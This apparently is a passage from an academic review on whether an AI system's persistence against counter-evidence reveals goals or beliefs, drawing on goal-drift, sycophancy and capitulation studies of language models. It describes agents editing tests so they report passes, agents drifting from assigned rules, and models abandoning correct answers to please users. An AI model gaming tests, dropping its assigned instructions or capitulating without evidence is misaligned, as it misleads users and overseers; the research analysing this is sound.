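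They also cite cases where people's motivation doesn't match their expectations. People with a drug addiction can expect a drug to be unrewarding and still feel a strong compulsion to take it. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel urges to do things they believe will have no effect. A defender of Clark could assign the expectation and the urge to different predictions with different precisions, but would then need to explain what makes one of those predictions function as an urge.

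Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (2024), discuss Klein's example of a similar difficulty, which arises when people learn that something is no longer worth having. To make someone drink, the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water" has to resist correction during long periods of thirst. But if she learns that the water is contaminated, the prediction should change at once. No fixed value of k allows both. Clark can say that k changes with the context, but Junker and colleagues warn against explaining this by an agent who adjusts precision as she sees fit, because that explanation would rely on the desires that the mechanism was supposed to replace.

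### Preferences inside active inference

Junker and colleagues reply to the demand for separate states by pointing to a newer kind of active-inference model, which they trace to a 2015 paper by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues. An agent in such a model compares policies, or courses of action, by their expected free energy. This is the sum of ambiguity, which is lower for policies that are likely to teach the agent something, and risk, which is lower for policies likely to lead to outcomes the agent prefers. The agent tends to choose policies with low expected free energy.

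A probability distribution over outcomes represents both what the agent prefers and how strongly. Suppose an agent prefers seeing red to seeing blue by 0.9 to 0.1. It is certain to see blue if it stays where it is, and it gives itself an even chance of seeing red if it goes through a door. The usual measure of risk is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or how far the outcomes the agent expects differ from those it prefers. Staying scores 2.30 and the door scores 0.51, so the agent will favour the door if both policies are equally informative. With a weaker preference of 0.6 to 0.4, the scores are 0.92 and 0.02, and the door's advantage is half as large.

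Junker and colleagues show that belief and desire can be separate in such a model. Their agent prefers red but explores an environment that turns out to be entirely blue. It stores what it learns about the environment in one table of probabilities and its preferred outcomes in another, so it comes to expect blue everywhere while still preferring red. Yon and colleagues had suggested that models which predict future errors might restore the distinction between belief and desire, but thought that theorists had not yet taken that step. Junker and colleagues read existing models as already keeping the two separate, even though the models' builders describe preferences as a kind of prior belief. A "belief" in this technical sense can have either direction of fit, depending on the decision-making system it is part of.

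The preference for red would pass a persistence test, since it survives everything the agent learns about blue. It survives because the formula for updating beliefs about the environment never applies to it, not because k is low. The preference is a desire because the agent uses it to rank policies.

In some versions of these models, the agent learns its preferences from what it observes. Junker and colleagues describe one by Sajid and colleagues, in which the agent comes to prefer whatever it encounters most often. In simulations where it met obstacles more often than its goal, it learned to seek out the obstacles. Junker and colleagues consider this a poor account of how people learn what they like, since one bite is often enough to tell whether you like a dish. They also think that preferences learned this way are hard to distinguish from beliefs. Still, these preferences steer the agent's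 choices while changing with the evidence, which is a problem for the view that a goal has to resist revision.

### Models that answer and models that act

Clark told the physicist Sean Carroll, in *Andy Clark on the Extended and Predictive Mind* (2023), that AI systems without bodies lack the loops of perception and action that ground people's understanding. He thought that training on the next word was "a very funny place to start" for building a system with such loops, though he called the matter an empirical question. A language model predicts text, and it may give a high probability to the words "all ten tests pass" without anything in it working to make the tests pass.

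Suppose a model that only answers questions says that a program passes all ten of its tests, and the user pastes in a report showing that it passes four. If the model now says four, its answer has fully updated, as with a k of 1. If it still says ten, its answer behaves as if k were low. But the model can't run or edit the program, and repeating "ten" doesn't fix it. On the predictive account, its persistence is therefore at most evidence of a stubborn belief, and it could also come from an entrenched disposition. The same applies to a model that developers have trained to hold a false claim against good evidence.

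A model of this kind can still affect the world through its reader. If it explained how to repair the program because doing so would make the tests pass, its answers would provide a link to action. But arguing that the tests already pass can at most convince the user. If a goal explains the arguing, it is to win agreement or avoid being corrected, and the persistence test has misidentified the goal's content.

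If the model is now given tools to edit the program and run the tests, it reads that four tests pass, changes the code and reruns the tests until all ten pass. If someone asks it halfway through how many tests pass, it should give the current number. A persistence test on that answer would detect a belief but not the goal guiding the edits. The model needs an accurate count as well as a target of ten, just as the person reaching for the mug needs to know where her hand is.

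The model could also change the tests so that they report ten passes whatever the program does. Because o in the formula is an observation, this closes the gap as effectively as repairing the program would. So even a clear link to action does not show whether the model's goal is a working program or a good report. A tester can find out only by varying the available means and results and watching what the model does.

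## How persistence is scored in AI systems and what the inference assumes

Some evaluations of AI agents treat persistence as a sign of purpose. The most explicit is FIT-Eval, which *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes for deciding how closely people should supervise a system. Evaluators watch the system's behaviour and score it from 0 to 4 on each of five scales: purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence. The average of the five scores determines the system's "intentionality level", which runs from 0 for an average below 1 to 4 for an average of 3.6 or more.

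Systems score higher on the purpose and temporal commitment scales if they persist. For purpose, a system scores 1 if it can restate its goal but is easily redirected, 2 if it keeps the goal within a single context, 3 if it keeps it through distractors or moderate disturbances, and 4 if its policies are robust and carry over to new contexts. For temporal commitment, it scores 0 if it abandons tasks immediately and 4 if it keeps to its plans even when someone is trying to disrupt them. A system that scores 2 on the other three scales averages 1.6 (level 1) if it scores 1 on both persistence scales, and 2.8 (level 2) if it scores 4 on both.

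Chiappetta and Mahari present FIT-Eval as an unvalidated proposal and warn that a system could fake a purpose during an evaluation. They describe its levels as thresholds for oversight, not as claims about consciousness. Persistence is a sensible measure for oversight, because a system that is hard to redirect needs more supervision whatever the cause, but it is a worse guide to whether the system has a purpose. A system that adopts whichever goal came up most recently scores low, yet an assistant might do this because it has one stable goal, to do what its user currently wants. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of evaluation methods, nevertheless lists FIT-Eval under goal-directed behaviour.

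*The Narrative Continuity Test* (Natangelo, 2025) proposes a framework for judging whether an AI system remains the same conversational partner over time. It sets out five requirements but no procedure or pass mark. One requirement, "goal persistence", is that the system should keep its objectives until it completes or openly revises them, and should put accuracy and safety ahead of pleasing the user. In Natangelo's example of a failure, a user says that vaccines cause autism, and a model that is supposed to give accurate information replies that there are debates.

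A separate requirement, semantic stability, covers the positions a system takes on facts and values. Natangelo distinguishes goals, which are what the system aims to do, from positions, which are what it asserts. But the example of semantic instability is the same vaccine exchange, extended so that the model first states the evidence correctly and then backs down. Backing down therefore counts as dropping both a goal and a position, and holding firm would have counted as keeping both. This is no problem for Natangelo, who wants systems to keep both, but a tester can't determine from the exchange whether a goal or a belief produced the answer.

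### Experiments on goal drift

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured persistence in a simulated stock market. A language model with trading tools plays a portfolio manager, and its system prompt tells it either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. The more profitable stocks pollute more, so the agent can't serve both goals at once. In one version, the agent trades for 30 quarters while it receives news of more successful competitors and emails from unhappy stakeholders. These messages push it towards the other goal but never directly instruct it to switch.

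The main drift score is the share of its budget that the agent invests in line with its assigned goal without this pressure, minus the share it invests that way under pressure. If it invests 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Arike and colleagues ran each setting with 20 random seeds on four models from 2024. When the prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. Drift fell significantly in every case when the prompt added that this was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore the other one.

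In a harder version, the agent had to pursue the other goal temporarily and then return to its original one. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, but in the most difficult condition it often failed to sell the ones it already held. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a temporary phase of only 16 steps.

Newer models do better at the original task. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found almost no drift over 30 steps in a set of models mostly from 2025. When these models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

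These results suggest that agents tend to continue whatever pattern is in their context. Arike and colleagues tested this by replacing an agent's earlier replies with random strings. Drift increased with the number of replaced replies, but it stayed much lower when a single repeated token filled the same length of text. They consider the evidence suggestive because most correlations with the original drift scores were not statistically significant. They also point out that an agent under pressure can stick to its goal just by copying its earlier moves. An agent with this kind of entrenched disposition could get a perfect persistence score.

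Menon and colleagues also tested a case where persistence was the wrong response. They had an agent maximise profits for 15 steps, then rewrote its system prompt to tell it to minimise emissions for another 10. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profits. Menon and colleagues count this as a failure to adopt the new goal, but a tester measuring attachment to profit would have given both models the highest score. The models may have missed the change or given more weight to the earlier conversation than to the new prompt, and their trades don't show which.

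### Keeping a goal and having one

Goal-drift experiments measure whether an agent keeps a goal someone has assigned it, whereas a persistence test is supposed to establish whether an unknown state is a goal at all. Arike and colleagues don't claim to establish that. They adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which treats a system as a rational agent with goals where that helps predict its behaviour, and make no claims about its internal states. They also leave aside any goals a model might have acquired in training.

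An agent can drop an assigned goal because it has another goal. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 programming tasks and a written rule to follow. One rule was to skip a repeated check of the user's login, which favoured efficiency over security. The code contained comments with arguments against the rule. GPT-5 mini broke the rule increasingly often, and in all ten runs by the ninth task. It showed no comparable drift when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured efficiency. Saebo and colleagues conclude that some models value security more than efficiency. If so, the agent's failure to keep its assigned goal is evidence of a different goal.

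The comments may also have changed what the agent believed about its instructions. In an experiment on privacy, for example, one comment said that auditors had found a serious breach and that the old practice must stop immediately. A loyal employee might reasonably conclude from this that the rule was out of date. An agent that reasoned the same way would still have the goal of serving the company but would have changed its belief about what the company wanted.

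Limited ability can also look like a lack of commitment. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cautions that an agent that repeatedly fails may have the goal but be unable to reach it. Several of the models Menon and colleagues tested correctly identified their new goal and spent new money accordingly, but didn't sell the stocks they had bought for the old one.

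### The inference in probabilities

How far persistence supports the verdict "goal" depends on how often goals and beliefs each persist. Bayes' rule gives the relation, where the bar means "given that":

P(goal | persists) / P(belief | persists) = [P(persists | goal) / P(persists | belief)] × [P(goal) / P(belief)]

The ratio in the first pair of square brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence. The last ratio is the prior odds, or how likely a goal was relative to a belief before the test.

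Persistence is weaker evidence of a goal when beliefs also tend to persist. Suppose, for illustration, that a state is equally likely to be a goal or a belief, that goals persist 90% of the time, and that beliefs persist 10% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so a state that persists has a 90% probability of being a goal. If beliefs instead persist 70% of the time, the ratio falls to 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.3, and the same behaviour raises the probability of a goal only from 50% to about 56%.

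If goals also change easily, persistence can even be evidence against a goal. When goals persist 60% of the time and beliefs 70%, the probability that a persistent state is a goal is about 46%.

Repeating the test helps only if the trials are independent. With a ratio of 0.9 to 0.7, reaching 90% confidence would take nine independent trials, all with the same result. But a model that ignores one article because it was trained to distrust uploads will probably ignore the next eight for the same reason, so the later trials add almost no evidence.

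The calculation also leaves out entrenched dispositions. Suppose all three kinds of state are equally likely at first, and goals and entrenched dispositions each persist 90% of the time. Even if beliefs persist only 10% of the time, the probability that a persistent state is a goal is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.9), or about 47%.

There is also little reason to start with even odds between a goal and a belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) contrasts language models with animals, whose behaviour usually comes from a few familiar drives such as feeding and fleeing. Researchers still disagree about which drives language models have, if any. If a tester initially thinks a belief is nine times as likely as a goal, a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of a goal only brings the odds to even.

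### Four assumptions

The likelihood ratio is high only if beliefs give way to counter-evidence far more often than goals do and the tester can see this difference in the answers. Meeting these conditions takes four assumptions, each of which can fail.

1. **The system receives the message as evidence.** Gemini 3 broke this assumption when it dismissed Karpathy's articles as fakes. Capitulation breaks the assumption from the other side, because a message that contains no evidence at all changes the answer.
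2. **Beliefs yield to evidence.** Stubborn beliefs break this assumption, whether they belong to people with delusions or to models that developers have trained to hold a false claim. They make persistence more common among beliefs and so lower the ratio.
3. **Goals do not yield to evidence.** Sue's support for the 49ers and Brown's hope for a raise both break this assumption. Such cases make persistence less common among goals, which lowers the ratio as well.
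4. **The answer expresses the state.** A model may agree with a user to please them while still representing the claim as false, or give a different answer because the tester reworded the question. An entrenched disposition breaks the assumption more completely, since there is no belief or goal for the answer to express.

The fourth assumption is especially hard to check in a chatbot. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* observes that the best evidence of deceptive intent is an action that contradicts what someone has said. If a man says he left his keys at home and then takes them out of his pocket, his action shows what he really believed. A model that only converses can contradict itself, but both statements are text, and it isn't obvious which one reflects its real belief.

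Failures of different assumptions can also cancel out. If a model has a stubborn belief but tends to agree with whoever is talking to it, it may give up its answer as soon as the tester presents good evidence. The tester would correctly classify the state as a belief, even though the model changed its answer to agree with the tester and not because of the evidence.

### Whether goals can be measured at all

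Some critics think that no improvement to the test could make it objective. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, start from a definition that scores how directed a system is towards a goal by how well its choices can be predicted by assuming it pursues that goal as well as possible. A mouse that heads straight for the cheese in a maze scores high, and one that wanders at random scores low. But if there is no cheese in the maze, no route is better than any other, so the definition can't distinguish wandering from pursuing cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard regard this as a technical problem that a better definition could fix.

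Their deeper objection is that observers can describe a goal in more or less detail. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to stop its hunger. Each description fits what the mouse has done so far, and there is always a more detailed one. This affects the likelihood ratio too, because P(persists | goal) has no definite value until the tester specifies the goal. For example, an agent that wants profit should ignore a stakeholder's email about emissions, while an agent that wants to satisfy the stakeholders should act on it.

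Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system doesn't settle the matter either. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They argue that systems can realise the same goal in many ways, and that a goal may depend partly on the environment. They conclude that goal-directedness measures how well a model of the system fits it, rather than an objective property of the system.

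A defender of measurement can accept much of this. Whether a model fits is still a factual question, because its predictions can be wrong. Smolin and Wilder tested attributions of belief this way, and a researcher could test attributions of goals by predicting choices in new situations. Replacing the cheese with other food would rule out some descriptions of the mouse's goal. It would never leave just one description, because behaviour alone does not determine a system's goals. But a tester who only wants to distinguish a goal from a belief may not need the exact description. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves allow that such measures can be useful heuristics if researchers make their assumptions clear.

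The failed classifier is also weak evidence that goals can't be found inside a system, because it compared the weights of many separate networks. A single network might still represent its current goal in its activations. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues looked for such a representation in *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), using a coding model that was working through a list of small tasks. They found that the combined output of 122 attention heads, components that pass information from earlier tokens to later ones, carried the next task. They could usually get a correct description of the task from this output before the model began to write the code for it. When they copied the output into the model's processing of a program in another language, the model usually carried out the same task there with different code.

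This is good evidence that a model can represent what it is about to do in a form that guides its actions. It is weaker evidence of goals in general, because the prompt had already listed the tasks. Sen Sharma and colleagues also distinguish keeping a goal over time from keeping it despite obstacles, and the models they studied did not reliably do the latter.

The representation did last while the model wrote the code for a task, but probably because the model kept rereading its instructions. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that it repeatedly compares the prompt with the code written so far to work out what remains. When they changed what the heads read from the prompt partway through a task, they could make the model switch to a different one, which suggests that the goal had persisted because the instructions stayed the same.

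## Answers given up without evidence

Language models often abandon a correct answer to a factual question when a user tells them it is wrong. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) calls this capitulation under pushback, and points out that a user who doubts a correct answer is the one least likely to notice that the retraction is wrong. The user doesn't need to suggest another answer. In an experiment by Laban and colleagues, which *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) summarises, asking only "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers on average across ten models and seven classification tasks.

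Models differ widely in how often they give up an answer without evidence. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that pushback with no content overturned 0.8% of eligible answers from Gemma-2-9B, 10.7% from Mistral-7B and 38.6% from Llama-3.1-8B. The most effective style of pushback also varies. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) compared the same two styles in two model families and found that a different style worked significantly better in each.

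If a model gives up an answer when asked "are you sure?", a persistence test would class that answer as a belief, even though the model received no evidence against it. Supplying real counter-evidence doesn't remove the problem, because any message containing evidence against an answer also signals that the user disagrees with it. If disagreement alone is enough to change the answer, the tester can't tell whether the evidence had any effect.

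Suppose that evidence alone would make a model give up 90% of its beliefs and 10% of its goals. The model would then be nine times as likely to give up a belief as a goal, so giving up a statement would be evidence that it expressed a belief. Now suppose that disagreement alone also makes the model withdraw 60% of the statements that the evidence would have left in place. The model would then give up 96% of its beliefs and 64% of its goals, so the ratio would fall from 9 to 1.5 and giving up a statement would be much weaker evidence of a belief.

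This example assumes that models withdraw statements of their goals as readily as statements of fact. A model might sincerely say that it wants to keep a customer's data private, then deny having that goal when the user objects, while continuing to protect the data. The nearest evidence comes from moral judgements, which reflect what a speaker values. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) gave eight models moral dilemmas that have no correct answer, recorded each model's own judgement, and traced how it changed under disagreement. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, measured how often user pressure made two small models reverse a verdict that someone had done nothing wrong. Llama-3.1-8B did so in 33% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 54%. A moral verdict isn't a goal, but these rates give a tester little reason to assume that a model would stand by a sincere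 statement of its goals when a user objects.

### Who makes the claim

Shapira and colleagues treat capitulation as a failure of in-context updating, the generally useful process by which a model revises its answers in light of information in its context. They think researchers' usual description of capitulation as deference to the user puts too much emphasis on the user.

They tested two frontier models from OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, and two from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing the wrong option that another model had found most plausible. The sentence appeared either alongside the question or in a challenge after the model had answered.

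The models often adopted the wrong answer whoever endorsed it. An expert, a textbook, several independent sources or a lookup tool influenced them far more than a user who said "I believe the answer is C". A friend or stranger with no credentials influenced them less than the user did. When the prompt said that a source had been right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, the models adopted its answer more often at the higher percentages. If the user backed one wrong answer and a more credible source backed another, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's.

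The models respond to how well supported a claim appears to be. A professor's word is evidence even when the professor is wrong, and Shapira and colleagues judge a revision by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer is true. By that standard, a model errs when it gives an unsupported claim too much weight. The models also accepted claims about where information came from too readily. A user's report that a tool had returned an answer swayed most of them nearly as much as the tool itself did. But Gemini 3 gave far more weight to its own search than to Karpathy's uploads.

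### The same kind of answer, opposite verdicts

Shapira and colleagues also compared how often each model adopted an answer from the user and from a source described as trustworthy. The two Claude models differed greatly. The last two rows below are calculated from their figures, assuming that a model keeps its own answer when it doesn't adopt the suggested one.

| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
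|---|---|---|
| Adopts the user's answer | 21% | 78% |
| Adopts the credible source's answer | 27% | 98% |
| Keeps its own answer against the credible source | 73% | 2% |
| Likelihood ratio for "goal" when the answer persists | 1.2 | 45 |

In these averages, half the questions were ones the model had answered correctly, paired with a false claim, and half were ones it had answered wrongly, paired with a true claim. A model that rejected every false claim and accepted every true one would score 50%. If the two halves count equally, Sonnet 5's 98% means it accepted at least 96% of the credible source's false claims. Opus 5's 27% means it accepted at most 54% of the true ones, so it looks robust partly because it rejected corrections it should have accepted.

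Suppose a tester uses the credible source as counter-evidence and classes a model's answers as goals if the model keeps more than half of them. Opus 5's answers to exam questions would then count as goals and Sonnet 5's as beliefs. This would misclassify Opus 5's answers, because a model can keep answering C to a chemistry question without wanting the answer to be C.

A fixed threshold fails because the likelihood ratio differs so much between models. If we treat all these answers as beliefs and again assume that goals persist 90% of the time, the ratio for Opus 5 is 0.9 / 0.73, or about 1.2, so persistence is almost no evidence of a goal. For Sonnet 5 the ratio is 0.9 / 0.02, or 45. A tester who calibrated the test on Sonnet 5 and began with even odds would be 98% confident that any persistent answer was a goal. The same rule would misclassify nearly three quarters of Opus 5's factual answers.

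The choice of model also matters more than whether the claim has any support. Replacing the user with a credible source raised adoption by 6 points in Opus 5 and 20 in Sonnet 5, but the two models differed by 57 points when the claim came from the user and by 71 when it came from the source. When Shapira and colleagues prompted the models not to be too agreeable, the models adopted claims less often from credible sources as well as from the user. Anti-sycophancy training could have the same side effect.

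### Approval or overweighted information

The older explanation is that models learn to seek approval. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2024, first released in 2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants across four kinds of free-form task. To look for a cause, they examined data in which people had chosen the better of two responses. They described each pair with 23 features and fitted a statistical model that predicted the human choice with 71.3% accuracy. Other things being equal, people preferred responses that matched the user's beliefs, and the researchers concluded that such preferences were probably part of the cause.

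Later work narrows this explanation. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets with a grader that accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Training on such data may therefore reward well-founded agreement as well as flattery.

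Shapira and colleagues tested whether models are trying to win approval at the moment they answer. They told a model either that the user would see its answer and could respond, or that only a private grader would see it. In both cases, they said its score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false belief had about the same effect either way. The models used the same instructions in a separate task where the best choice depended on who would receive the reply, so they had not simply ignored them.

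This counts against an active goal of pleasing the user, but it doesn't rule out human ratings as the original cause. If training rewards agreement often enough, agreeing could become a habit that persists regardless of who is reading. The model would then give up its answers out of habit rather than to win approval, even though raters' approval had created the habit.

Shapira and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, whose weights are public, to test whether capitulation and useful updating share a mechanism. For each weight, they estimated how much setting it to zero would suppress capitulating answers and how much it would disturb ordinary ones. They then zeroed the 1,000 most promising weights, about one in ten million. The share of answers that Llama abandoned when the user pushed back fell from 84.7% to 48.6%, and both models' general abilities stayed close to normal. Zeroing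 1,000 random weights of similar size changed nothing.

The same cut made the models less responsive to reliable sources, even when those sources were right. When Llama had answered wrongly and a reliable source gave the correct option, the log-odds of that option rose by 6.14 before the cut and by only 2.86 after it. In Qwen, the increase shrank from 24.86 to 18.72. When Shapira and colleagues selected weights again using only claims from reliable sources, they recovered 39% of the original set in Llama and 30% in Qwen. Selecting for plain factual recall recovered 1% or less, while repeating the original selection with new examples recovered 85% and 70%. The two mechanisms therefore overlap, but far from completely.

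Some results don't fit the idea that models give too much weight to weak evidence. When the user said only that they really wanted a certain option to be correct, Llama changed its answer on 57.7% of questions and Qwen on 73.6%. When the user claimed that the option *was* correct, the rates were 57.4% and 51.3%. A wish carries no information about a science question, so a model that weighed evidence, even badly, should respond to it much less than to a claim. The models may have treated the wish as a request for approval, or the mention of the option may have been enough to sway them. The weight cut also had little effect on how often the models reversed moral verdicts, which fell from 33% to 28% in Llama and from 54% to 52% in Qwen, so models may withdraw value judgements through a different mechanism.

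### What each stage of training adds

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that researchers disagree about the cause of sycophancy partly because they are measuring two different behaviours: deferring to a claim that appears in the prompt alongside the question, and dropping an answer in conversation after someone objects to it. They measured both in 13 versions of open models from five families, ranging from base models, which have had only pre-training, to released assistants.

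They also separated how firmly a model holds its answer from how far a suggestion moves it:

lead = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

push = lead before the suggestion − lead after it

Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and a rival 10%. Its lead, measured as the natural log of the ratio of the two probabilities, is about 2.1. If a suggestion changes the probabilities to 50% and 40%, the lead drops by 1.9 to 0.2, and the model keeps its answer. A model that started at 50% and 30% has a lead of only 0.5, so the same drop would make it switch. Under a persistence test, the first model's state would count as a goal and the second's as a belief, although the suggestion lowered both leads by the same amount.

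Post-training increased the lead by a factor of about two to twenty. Released models therefore changed their answers less often than base models when the suggestion came with the question, even though they gave the suggestion at least as much weight. A larger lead might partly explain Opus 5's low adoption rates.

Deference to a claim in the prompt was already present in every base model. Yao and colleagues compared how base and released versions ranked pairs of sources, such as a professor and a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Both versions ranked the same source higher in 196 of 200 comparisons. Some of this deference does not depend on the source's credibility. A sentence that only mentioned an option, without endorsing it, had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement, which makes the effect of bare wishes less surprising.

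Models gave up answers in conversation for a different reason. After a model answered correctly, Yao and colleagues replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models they could test this way mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained version gave up its answers more often than its base model did, at every level of firmness. Released models gave up more than half of their least firmly held answers and between 6% and 52% of their most firmly held ones.

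Naming an alternative had a stronger effect. When the user replied "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong option, the post-trained models switched on 61% to 100% of questions, and most of them gave up firm answers nearly as readily as loosely held ones. Evidence of a fixed strength shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount, so it should overturn loosely held answers more often than firm ones. Yao and colleagues conclude that these models were complying with the user. Qwen2.5 Instruct was an exception, switching on nearly all of its least firm answers but only about a quarter of its firmest.

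Human ratings can't fully explain this compliance, because it appeared as soon as developers had trained the models on worked examples. In the Tülu-3 family, the version trained only on worked examples gave in most, and the next stage, which used preferences between responses, made the model give in less. In OLMo-2, giving in to the bare objection increased at each stage. The worked examples may have taught the models to accept correction gracefully, but the experiment doesn't identify which part of the training caused the compliance.

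A model can come to seem more responsive during post-training while its knowledge hardly changes. The base and released versions of Llama-3.1 scored 64% and 67% on the same questions, but only the released version readily gave up correct answers in response to an objection that gave no evidence. These results come mainly from models with seven or eight billion parameters, and Yao and colleagues read each answer from a single token, so the models had no chance to reason first.

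### Room to reconsider

It matters whether a model can write a reply before giving its final answer. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, put the same bare objection to four small open models but let them reply first. Lee recorded how often each model abandoned a correct answer (the cave rate) and how often it repaired a wrong one (the correction rate).

With replies limited to 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B gave up 8.4% of its correct answers under pushback and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones, which left its accuracy about the same. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it gave up 13.6% of its correct answers and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones, which raised its accuracy by 5.7 points.

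Whether pushback helps overall depends on how many answers were right to begin with. If a is the initial accuracy, c the correction rate and k the cave rate, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

Qwen3-4B began at 66% accuracy. After pushback, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and gave up 13.6% of its right ones, so its accuracy changed by 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136, a gain of about 5.7 percentage points. Pushback raises accuracy when initial accuracy is below c / (c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers corrected and k is the share of right answers given up. This break-even point is 76% for Qwen3-4B. OLMo-2 7B, tested on grade-school science questions, began at 76.6%, above its break-even point of 74.2%, and its accuracy fell by an estimated 1.2 points, though the uncertainty range included a gain.

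A model that corrects a wrong answer after "are you sure?" hasn't received any evidence from the user either, but the question may prompt it to work through the problem again and find a reason of its own. That looks like a belief responding to reasons, while abandoning a correct answer usually does not. A persistence test counts both as giving way. Even with full replies, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the correct answers it had initially given with at least 90% confidence, so uncertainty can't explain all of the caving.

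Letting a model write a full reply can also reverse the test's result. When Lee made OLMo-2 7B answer immediately, it never changed its answer, right or wrong. When it could write a full reply, it abandoned 19.7% of its correct answers. It opened 80% of those replies by conceding to the user, so a tester who read only the openings would greatly overestimate how often it changed its answer.

Lee found signs that reasoning also separates caving from self-correction inside the model. A probe trained to predict self-correction also helped predict caving when replies were short, but added nothing once the model could finish reasoning. This matters for the link Shapira and colleagues found between sycophancy and useful updating, because their prompts told the models to return only an option letter. Models allowed to reason might keep the useful updating while resisting more of the pressure. That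 is speculative for frontier models, since Lee tested none. The weight-cutting experiment also shows a causal connection, which a probe can't.

### Persuasion over several turns

Most of these experiments stop after one challenge, but a determined user may continue much longer. *SPINE* (2026) tests conversations of up to 25 turns, with each new challenge written in response to the model's last reply. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, used shorter conversations but a wider range of persuasion methods. They asked six models yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medical research and hateful language. GPT-4o then supplied up to four turns of misinformation that relied on repetition, logic, credibility or emotion. After each turn, the researchers asked the original question again separately and recorded the model's answer, because a model may reject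 an argument in its reply and still answer differently afterwards.

The robustness score is 100 minus the percentage of questions on which a model switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one within four turns. With the basic appeals, the average score was 71.7 for GPT-4o-mini but only 3.5 for Llama 3.2-3B, which made 82.5% of its changes after the first message. Larger models were not reliably more stable, since Qwen2.5-7B scored 49.3 and the 72-billion-parameter version scored 32.5. The models tested are older and include no frontier system, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

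Many of the messages offered what looked like reasons, so the models that gave way weren't purely capitulating. A model that can't look anything up may be unable to tell that a statistic is false. Still, framing irrelevant to the question made a large difference. GPT-4o-mini scored 84.0 on general knowledge with the basic appeals and 64.5 when its system prompt also described it as having low self-esteem.

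When Huang and colleagues asked models to state their confidence, robustness fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject. They had thought the request might stabilise answers, because people who reflect on their attitudes often become harder to persuade. Qwen2.5-7B's score on hateful language dropped from 61.1 to 4.9 under the basic appeals. But some models became more robust, and Mistral 7B's score on medical questions rose from 4.7 to 28.1.

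Huang and colleagues suggest that stating confidence may amplify hidden uncertainty, or that the extra task may interfere with keeping an answer stable, but they tested neither explanation. Stated confidence tended to fall over several turns before an answer changed, so confidence ratings can give a tester a finer measure than yes or no. But asking for them can also change whether the model keeps its answer.

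## Answers that change with the wording of the question

Language models sometimes change an answer that nobody has disputed, only because someone asks the question differently. Researchers call this prompt sensitivity. Causes can include paraphrasing the question, reordering the options, asking for a number instead of a letter, presenting the same facts with a different emphasis, or giving the model a character to play.

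In a persistence test, the tester asks the model about p before and after giving it counter-evidence, then compares the two answers. The prompts can't be identical, because only one contains the evidence, and the tester may also reword the question so that the model doesn't just copy its first reply. A change in the answer may therefore come from the new wording, and a repeated answer may be luck. A model that picked yes or no at random would repeat its answer half the time, so the test would class half of its answers as goals and half as beliefs, even though none of them reflected a stable state.

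Two questions that ask for the same judgement can produce different verdicts. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) asked eleven frontier models for moral verdicts, either on whether an action was wrong or on whether it was acceptable, and found that pressure from a user shifted answers towards "no". Suppose a model thinks an action was fine. If asked whether the action was wrong, the model says no, and pressure towards "no" leaves that answer in place. If asked whether it was acceptable, the model says yes, and the same pressure may change the answer. A tester could then record persistence in the first case and giving way in the second, although the model began with the same opinion.

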